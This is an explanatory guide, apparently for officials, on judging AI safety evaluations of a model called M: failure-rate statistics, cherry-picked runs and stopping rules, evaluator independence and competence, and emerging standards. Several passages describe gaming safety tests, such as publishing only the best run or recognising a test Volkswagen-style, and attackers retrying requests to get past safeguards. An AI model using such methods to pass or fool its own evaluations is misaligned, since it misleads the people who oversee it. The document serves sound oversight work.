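All of these bounds concern a single request, but the official may care more about a single attacker. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300, so M could meet its limit and still help most people who persist.

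If legislators want no more than a 1% chance of success over 100 attempts, the success rate per request can be at most about 0.01%. Showing that would take roughly 30,000 independent requests with no successes. An automated test can run that many, but experts could not score them all by hand.

The formula depends on how the failures are spread. Suppose two models each have a failure rate of 1%, but the first fails 1% of the time on every request, while the second always fails on one request in 100 and never on the rest. Someone who repeats one request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help from the first model, but gets help from the second only if that request is a bad one. The second model is easier to repair, because its developer can find and fix the bad requests, but it is no safer against an attacker who tries 100 different requests.

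NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, gives an example of this difference. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of puzzles, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. When a question was repeated, the models were more consistent on table questions than on fallacy questions, but their scores varied more between different table questions than between different fallacy questions.

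The company sent each request to M only once, so it cannot tell which pattern M follows. A few repeats of each request may be enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fitted a statistical model to five trials per task and closely matched the results of 80 trials. However, that method needs some failures, and a company with two failures in 500 has very little data to fit.

### The best of twenty runs

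Every calculation so far fails if the company chooses which results to publish. Suppose M's true failure rate is 2%, twice the limit, and the company tests it in runs of 100 requests. One run has a 0.98^100, or 13%, chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one of 20 runs is clean is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^20 ≈ 94%

The company can then truthfully publish "no failures in 100 requests". Anyone who saw all 20 runs would find about 40 failures in 2,000 requests and estimate a rate near 2%.

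Longer runs are much harder to exploit. At the same true rate, a run of 300 is clean only 0.2% of the time, so 20 such runs have about a 5% chance of including a clean one. A minimum run length therefore gives some protection even before an inspector looks for missing runs.

Honest staff can bias a result in the same way by deciding when to stop testing. The company could pass with no failures in 299 requests, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Under any one of these rules, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. But if the company checks at 299 requests, continues to 473 if it has not passed, and then to 628 if it still has not, the chance rises to about 9%.

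*CORE-RL* recommends testing in stages, adding requests only while a pass still looks possible, which can save a good deal of money. *Two Conformal Constructions* points out that stopping rules that depend on the results need a different calculation, called a sequential procedure. A standard can allow stages if the company fixes them in advance and uses such a procedure. It should not let a company that saw two failures in 500 requests send another 128 and apply the ordinary bound.

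The choice of analysis can also change how strong a result looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared an AI model with the top-rated human reviewer of scientific papers on factual correctness. One reasonable analysis gave a p-value of 0.046, barely under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and another gave less than 0.001. The researchers reported both, but a company that preferred one result would be tempted to publish only that one.

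The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which the company writes down the requests, the number of runs, the scoring and the analysis before it starts, and gives a dated copy to someone else. If it later changes the plan, a reader can see what it changed.

### Where to set the threshold

A regulator relying on a test result can mistakenly pass a model that breaks the limit, which is a miss, or stop one that meets it, which is a false alarm. According to MAA, factory inspectors call the chance of a miss the consumer's risk and the chance of a false alarm the producer's risk. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide for defence testers, recommends plotting the chance of passing against the true rate, so that planners can see both risks and the amount of testing together.

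The table does this for three possible rules. Under each rule, a model with a true rate of 1% has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

| Rule | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.4% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 299 requests | 74% | 30% | 5% |
| At most 2 in 628 | 97% | 54% | 5% |
| At most 12 in 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 94% | 4% |

If M's true rate is 0.4%, it is well within the limit but would fail the shortest test 70% of the time. The company can reduce that risk by paying for more requests. A good arrangement is for the regulator to fix the chance that an unsafe model passes and let the company choose the length of the test. This gives a company with a safe model a reason to test more, while longer tests do little to help an unsafe model pass.

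The acceptable chance of a miss depends on how much harm misses and false alarms would do. A false alarm delays a useful product and wastes money on safeguards, and companies and legislators will be less willing to listen to a regulator that raises many of them. A miss may let an intruder into a clinic, and nobody can undo the theft of patient records. The 5% in these examples is only a convention. For severe harms a regulator could require 99% confidence, which raises the minimum number of consecutive requests without a failure from 299 to 459.

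The regulator should compare the limit with the confidence bound, never with the observed rate. This is ordinary practice elsewhere. NIST (2020) describes instrument tests in which evaluators usually calculate both an estimate and its confidence bounds before deciding whether the instrument meets the standard. In a test of dangerous abilities, if M completes three of 40 practice break-ins, it scores 7.5%, but the upper bound is about 18%. A regulator whose rule takes effect at 15% therefore cannot conclude that M's true rate is below that limit.

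Even the upper bound accounts only for sampling error, not for weak elicitation, attack methods not yet invented, or test requests that poorly represent the risk. A regulator can allow for these by setting the limit below the level it considers dangerous. If 1% is the highest failure rate the public should tolerate, the rule could require an upper bound below 0.5%, which takes at least 598 requests without a failure. The size of this margin is a judgement, and the regulator should publish its reasons so that others can challenge them.

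### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance supports much of this, though most of that guidance is voluntary and some is unfinished. NIST published AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as a draft on 30 January 2026. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST described the practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March. In early December, it still listed no final version. A regulator can borrow from the draft but should not cite it as a settled standard.

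The draft says a score can vary because a model may answer the same question differently each time and because the test could have contained other questions. It also accepts that an analysis may leave out other factors, such as the format of the prompt. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. Princeton's researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same AI agent often gets different results on the same task. They run each task five times themselves. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average gives a badly formatted answer the same weight as a deleted database.

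AI 800-3 is a finished publication that offers methods but sets no pass marks. It recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this often gave narrower error bars than simpler methods. The narrower error bars depend on extra assumptions, so an official who receives such an analysis should ask for the simple one as well. If M passes only under the mixed model, those assumptions deserve a close look.

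In July, the international network published a guide that AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the network's first. The guide tells evaluators to report uncertainty, calculate beforehand how many test items they need, and record the settings they tried and discarded. It calls preregistration best practice. The network also wants evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final test.

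That split would leave 100 to 150 of the company's 500 requests. Even with no failures, the upper bound would be between 2% and 3%, so the company would need a larger set from the start. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb. It does not cover safeguard tests, including automated tests of refusals, or the interpretation of results. The claim about M is outside its scope for both reasons, although the arithmetic is the same.

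According to the network's guide, the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A provider that reported a result of 0.4% without an error bar, the number of runs or the error rate of its scoring software would have trouble demonstrating reproducibility.

NIST has since moved on to human trials. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a system ("SI" stands for super intelligence). Getting a large enough sample is harder in human trials, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed, because each data point takes a summer of one person's time, while a request to a system takes a few seconds. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027.

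## Judging whether the evaluator is independent and competent

Suppose an outside firm repeats the company's test properly. It sends 2,000 different requests to version 3 of M and reports four failures, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.46%, well under the 1% limit. The official then has to decide whether to believe the firm. It may have underreported failures to please a client, or its staff may not recognise usable attack code.

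Most of what can compromise an evaluator comes out in the answers to six questions.

| Question | An answer that should worry the official |
|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | The company talked to four firms and took the one with the gentlest test plan. |
| Who pays, and when? | The company pays half the fee after it has read the findings. |
| Who can end the contract? | The company can, at any time and without giving a reason. |
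| Who controls publication? | The company can delete evidence, and the evaluator may not mention it. |
| What else does the evaluator sell? | It earns ten times the fee by installing M for other clients. |
| Who has worked for whom? | The lead tester left the company in the spring, or hopes to join it. |

A worrying answer is a reason to check more of the work, but it does not prove that the result is false. Legal definitions of independence often cover only some of these questions. For example, the Illinois requirement that auditors be "financially independent" does not obviously cover publication or job offers.

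### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons and reports to the state's pollution board. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

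Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the board's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
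- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

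Late in the second year the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that anyone would check. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of particle readings as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

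The new rules cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Among the auditors' particle readings, 39% still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

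The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year at the plants where the bonus applied, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They expected some parts to fail on their own. For example, an auditor with a better fee and no backchecks could keep the money and still take a bribe.

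### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. The arrangement therefore mattered more than the choice of auditors. Gujarat already had certificates, rotation and penalties on paper, which is more than a law provides if it only requires AI evaluators to be "competent" and "independent".

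A regulator could use the backchecks almost unchanged for a claim like the one about M. Suppose the evaluator reported a failure rate of 0.4% but the true rate was 5%. A second team that resent 100 randomly chosen requests would see three or more failures about 88% of the time. If the true rate were 0.4%, the team would see three or more failures less than 1% of the time. The regulator could also check whether the fee would cover the hours the evaluator claims to have spent. If it would not, the regulator should ask who paid for the rest.

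Random assignment is harder to copy in AI evaluation. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year, but few organisations can test a frontier model at all, and one that is good at testing for biological risks may be poor at testing for cyberattacks. A regulator could still choose at random among the two or three qualified to test for a given risk.

Paying evaluators for accuracy could do harm. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but when two teams search M for a dangerous ability, the better team finds more. If a bonus depended on agreeing with the second team, an evaluator would lose it for discovering an attack that the second team missed. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay evaluators at agreed milestones, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

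Gujarat's factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports. In the year before the study, the board had ordered electricity or water cut off at least once at about 10% of them. Nobody has comparable power under the White House accord, so more honest evaluators might produce better reports without making any model safer.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency did not give a security the top AAA rating, the bank would go to another, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. The government had officially designated the agencies, so a state licence for AI evaluators would not by itself prevent the same problem.

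Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that payment is part of the cause. One study compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and one paid by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency probably had the most business at stake. Another study found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

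The Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the plant, but most reforms in finance did not go that far. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to require payment upfront, which stops an issuer from paying only for a rating it likes, but an agency still depends on issuers for future business. The market for frontier AI evaluation looks more like the ratings market than Gujarat's, because a handful of companies would be the main customers and an evaluator that lost one of them could lose much of its income.

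### Who should choose and who should pay

There are four basic arrangements, and a law can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hires | The company | The company | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| A pooled fund assigns | The fund's administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | Needs a law and enough qualified evaluators |
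| The regulator appoints | The regulator | The company under test | The regulator has to decide when to order a test |
| The government tests | No outside evaluator | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Pay caps, budget cuts and political pressure |

Britain already has a version of the third arrangement. Its Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent "skilled person" review of a bank or other regulated firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator that copied this should appoint the reviewer itself. Drug approval offers a precedent for funding government testing. Since 1992, American pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, while the agency decides whether to approve the drugs.

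Kalkar and colleagues favour a pooled fund. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications, but it could not choose the replacement. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The proposal directly addresses the incentive that corrupted the ratings. However, Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation business, which compulsory fees would help to finance. The Gujarat study did not test such fees, because the researchers raised the money for their pool themselves.

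A voluntary fund is a weaker safeguard of independence. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

The closest American model for compulsory fees is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals. It decides who may audit public companies, inspects parts of those audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay "accounting support fees" to fund it, and it can take legal action against those that do not. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, although the law limits which other services an auditor can sell to the same client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress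 to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress declined.

The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for collecting money and inspecting evaluators, but not for taking the choice of evaluator away from companies. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar inspections for AI evaluators. The body that designates the evaluators would review some evaluations picked at random, some with especially serious consequences, and any that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion was unsupported, the evaluator would have to pay for more testing, and it could lose its designation for serious or repeated failures.

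### The case for letting companies hire

Companies have some good arguments for choosing their own evaluators. The leading developers release a new model about every two months, and a fund that had to invite bids and convene a committee might still be choosing an evaluator for version 3 when version 4 came out. An evaluator that already knows the company's systems also wastes less time. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official argued that companies know the technology best. Most auditing in other industries is already done by auditors the company chose.

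The need for speed is a reason to choose the evaluator early, but it doesn't require the company to make the choice. A fund could assign an evaluator to each developer for two years, so that someone is ready whenever a new version arrives. The company's expertise is useful for drafting the test plan and pointing out an unqualified evaluator. The PCAOB inspects financial auditors, who also face limits on what else they can sell, but no comparable body inspects AI evaluators.

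A legislator who cannot set up a fund soon could let companies hire their own evaluators on two conditions. The regulator would repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests, and it could appoint a second evaluator at the company's expense. This would keep much of the speed of direct hiring and add the most easily copied part of the Gujarat package.

### The evaluators of 2026

The field is small. Its main association, the AI Evaluator Forum, has twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them grew with money from donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Kalkar and colleagues write that the practice "relies on the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies".

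Anthropic selected METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true of any voluntary arrangement, no matter how good the evaluator is.

Accenture's role raises the question of what else an evaluator sells. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues describe it as an effort to create a full-service evaluation practice. A large consulting firm can supply far more staff than a nonprofit, and the field badly needs them. But the AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies, so an official should ask Accenture how much other work it does for Anthropic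 or with Anthropic's products. The same question applies to nonprofits and specialists. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, promotes its own tool, Watcher, and could sell it to a company it assesses.

#### Disputes over publication

Control over publication has already caused trouble. When six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both accounts are accurate, and the difference between vetoing conclusions and redacting findings became important within a month.

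In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But because readers can't see most of that evidence, they have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

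Redactions are not always this heavy. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. In either case, the regulator does not have to accept the public version. A law can let a company hide trade secrets from its competitors while giving the regulator the full report.

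#### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Critics also point to personal ties. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

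METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to test their models. These are reasonable answers about money and timing, but they don't address the worry that evaluators and developers think alike. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology about an ideological "monoculture", in which both groups have the same ideas about which risks matter.

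Such ties could bias a finding in either direction. Someone with friends at the company may go easy on M, while someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may be too quick to see danger in it. This bias matters less when others can check the finding. If the evaluator reports four failures in 2,000 requests, a second team can send the requests again and score the answers itself. A finding that "the risk is low" depends much more on personal judgement, so a regulator should want at least two evaluators with different backgrounds and should look at where they disagree. The Forum's open letter also asks companies to let evaluators publish such disagreements.

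### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a 19-page standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Among other conditions, the company whose AI is being evaluated must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist at the end includes whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the company or a direct competitor. A regulator with no standard of its own could start with AEF-1, but it would have to fill several gaps.

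Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in the checklist. Its question about employment covers only people who work for the evaluator and the AI developer at the same time. It misses a tester who left the developer last month, finished a consulting job there or is waiting for a job offer. An evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No". Scientific journals are stricter. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

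AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire remain an assessor. Nothing published indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a sensible rule for such cases when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

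Bak-Coleman adds that evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that an evaluator may soften its findings in the hope of getting access to the next model. These cases show that a team can fill in the checklist honestly and still leave the reader unaware of something important, though none shows that an evaluator changed a result. A regulator could fix most of this by adding a few questions about the past four years, job talks, competitors' stakes and major donors. But disclosure does little about the hope of future access, which remains an incentive as long as the company decides which evaluators to invite back.

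### Whether the evaluator can do the work

An evaluator with no ties to anyone in AI may also know little about how to test a model. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, so for now an official has to judge an evaluator by combining separate pieces of evidence.

Two international standards can help, if the official is clear about what each one covers. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for the competence of testing laboratories. A laboratory accredited under it for the test on M should be able to run that test consistently and keep proper records, but the accreditation does not establish that the test is a good one, or that its 2,000 requests represent the attacks that matter. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for organisations that audit and certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities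 and procedures. A firm that meets it may be well qualified to audit those systems at M's maker but have no experience of attacking models.

Proficiency tests give more direct evidence of competence. In forensic science, the organiser sends laboratories samples whose correct answers it knows, sometimes disguised as ordinary casework so that staff can't tell which ones are tests. The standard ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisations that run such schemes. For AI, a regulator could commission a model with ten planted ways around its safeguards and give each applicant 20 working days with it. An applicant that finds eight is probably better than one that finds two. Each applicant should also get a version without planted weaknesses, to catch any that report flaws that aren't there.

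Planted weaknesses will resemble known ones, so a good score doesn't prove that an evaluator would find a new kind. The tests would also need frequent renewal because, as Krywko (2026) points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Kalkar and colleagues mention a privacy qualification that holders renew every two years, which would probably be too slow for evaluators who attack frontier models.

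An evaluator should be approved for particular kinds of work. A team that is good at assessing AI tutors in classrooms has not shown that it can assess M's ability to help with cyberattacks. If no organisation has all the skills needed, several can work together, provided one of them is responsible for the result.

Until formal schemes exist, an official could ask the evaluator of M for:

- a serious weakness that it found in an earlier system and that the developer confirmed;
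- the names and relevant experience of the people who will do the testing, and the hours each will spend;
- its score for a well-known model on a public benchmark, to compare with the best published score;
- an explanation of how it will handle variation in M's answers, which Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi many evaluations ignore.

Independence and competence can conflict, because many of the best testers learned their trade at the companies they would now test. Barring them for life would weaken the team. One compromise, based on the heart specialists' rule, would be to let a former employee of M's maker help design and carry out the attacks, while colleagues without such ties score the answers and sign the findings.

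### Whether evaluations mainly help companies look safe

Some critics object to the whole arrangement because a company can use an outside evaluator's name to reassure the public without giving up any control. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Gyges goes further and argues that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

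A related objection concerns the burden of proof. If officials act only when an evaluator has demonstrated a danger, a company can go ahead whenever the evaluator finds none, even if the evaluator had only a week and poor tools. Critics who fear human extinction think the company should have to show that its system is safe before building or releasing it.

Supporters of evaluations reply that legislators find it easier to require a test when organisations can already run it. Illinois could hardly demand annual audits from 2028 if nobody knew how to do them. Evaluators have also found weaknesses that companies missed, as METR did in Anthropic's monitoring.

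A rule that compares the limit with the upper bound answers much of the second objection, because the company must then supply enough evidence to pass. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. This works for measurable claims, but it does not settle whether a company should be building ever more powerful models, which is a political decision that no evaluator can make.

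The first objection is strongest against voluntary evaluations, where the company gets the publicity and also decides what to do about the findings. A regulator can reduce the company's benefit by refusing to accept a voluntary evaluation in place of a legal duty. It can also treat an advertisement as misleading if it cites an evaluator's approval but omits the limits the evaluator attached.

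## Writing the standard and the report form

An official who has checked one evaluation of M will not want to write to every company with the same questions. A standard can specify in advance what companies and evaluators must do and record, and a report form makes their answers comparable. Both also have to work for future models.

People use the word "standard" loosely. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes voluntary guidelines published by agencies from standards as ISO, the international standards body, defines them: documents "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A company has to comply with either kind only if a law, regulation or contract requires it to. An official who reads that an evaluation "follows the standard" should therefore ask who approved the standard and what happens to a company that ignores it.

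### What to fix now and what to leave open

A standard can safely fix requirements that will still make sense when attack methods change. For M, it can require the evaluator to name the exact version, write the plan before testing, report every run and keep the logs. It can also require the regulator to compare the limit with the upper confidence bound.

The attack techniques, number of rewordings, tools and scoring software may all be out of date within months, so they belong in a method document, a shorter text that an expert agency can revise without going back to the legislature. NIST has begun to write such documents, including drafts on benchmarks and human trials, and one on designing evaluations, AI 200-2, released in August 2026. All three are voluntary, and when NIST announced the first, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

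The standard must then specify which edition of the method document applies. A simple rule is to use the edition in force on the day the evaluator fixed the test plan, so that nobody can switch editions after seeing the results. American federal agencies can incorporate only a specific edition of an outside document into their regulations, so an agency would have to adopt each new edition itself. That takes some work, but it prevents an outside body from changing the law by revising its own document.

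### Prescribing the test, the process or the evidence

A rule can prescribe the test itself, for example by requiring every developer to send the same 2,000 requests to its model. The results are easy to compare, and even a small agency can understand them. But once companies know the test, they can design their products to pass it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while it was running. Contamination could give an AI company a similar advantage without any intent to cheat. A prescribed test also becomes too easy as models improve.

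A rule can instead require a process in which the company identifies its cyber risks, tests for them and has a senior manager approve the results. Such a rule stays current for longer because it names no particular test. NIST's AI 200-2 is a detailed example. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". However, two companies could follow the method faithfully and still produce results that cannot be compared.

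The more serious weakness of process rules is that a company can comply on paper alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, so a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken its promise. Companies could write firmer policies, since one that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would score 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and some may do more in practice.

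The third option is to prescribe the evidence that a claim needs. Anyone who claims a failure rate below 1% would have to show an upper bound below 1% on requests the developer had not seen, and report every run. The company can choose its methods and adopt better ones without a change in the law. This option typically fails when a company submits a long, well-written file that the agency lacks the staff to challenge.

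For M, a regulator could rely mainly on the evidence rule and use the other two to cover its weaknesses. The regulator would define the class of requests so the company cannot pick an easy one. A short compulsory test, with fresh requests each time, would give a minimum basis for comparison. Process rules would cover only what an inspector can check later, such as who approved the plan and how long the company keeps its logs.

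### NIST's outline for a testing standard

The most ambitious American text, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), is still only an outline of a proposed international standard on the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems. NIST invited comments on it until 12 September 2025. A "zero draft" is a thorough first version that NIST writes to save time for the committees that negotiate formal standards.

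The outline would mainly define terms and responsibilities. In it, evaluation is the general term and testing is one way to evaluate. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. M could therefore pass verification because its filters work as the company designed them, but fail validation at a hospital that needs protection from instructions hidden in emails. The outline also calls for evaluators to document what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they made their main choices.

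The outline leaves specific test methods to an appendix because, according to NIST, the field is developing too fast to standardise technical details. It does not specify how many requests M's evaluator should send.

NIST has been slow to produce the testing draft. On 30 July 2026, its project page still listed only an outline for testing. By then the project had published a draft on a different subject, the public documentation of models and datasets. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes that draft as the project's first released document. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the NIST official who leads the work, reports that staff were turning the outlines and the comments into concrete text.

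A finished draft would go to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee proposed the draft and the international subcommittee took it up, the usual negotiations would begin, and NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. An official can use the outline's definitions today but cannot require anyone to comply with the outline.

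### The international network's guide

The July 2026 guide from the international network of government institutes is finished, but it is written for evaluators and binds no company. Nearly all its recommendations use the word "should". The parts most useful for writing a standard are about record-keeping.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to keep full logs of what the model received and produced, along with the logs of any AI system that scored the answers. It also wants them to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and to record every change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. If a regulator required all three practices, a company would find it much harder to publish only its best run, because it would have to label the others too.

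The guide leaves out safeguard tests, human trials, the design of new tests and most issues specific to testing agents. AISI says the network will next work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

### European standards

European standards have more legal force, although they too are voluntary. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and under the AI Act, a provider that complies with one is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance another way, which few companies would choose to do without a reason.

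Providers of the most capable general-purpose models may rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Code sets broad requirements, such as reproducibility, but no fixed test. The two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have concentrated on the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. A standard for a hiring tool would be little help in judging M's answers to cyberattack requests, so an official should check which part of the Act a European standard supports before relying on it.

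### STREAM

The most detailed text on reporting, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), comes from outside government. It sets out what an AI company's report on a new model should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological dangers. The eight authors work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research group GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. No recognised standards body has approved STREAM, so it is not a standard in ISO's sense.

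It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the evaluators built and scored the test, how hard they tried to bring out the model's ability, the model's results, the human or other results used for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. For each criterion, a report can get no credit, half credit for meeting a stated minimum, or full credit. To earn half credit for describing the threat, for example, a company must name the ability it measured and the kind of attacker it considered. For full credit, it must also justify the test and state any major limitations.

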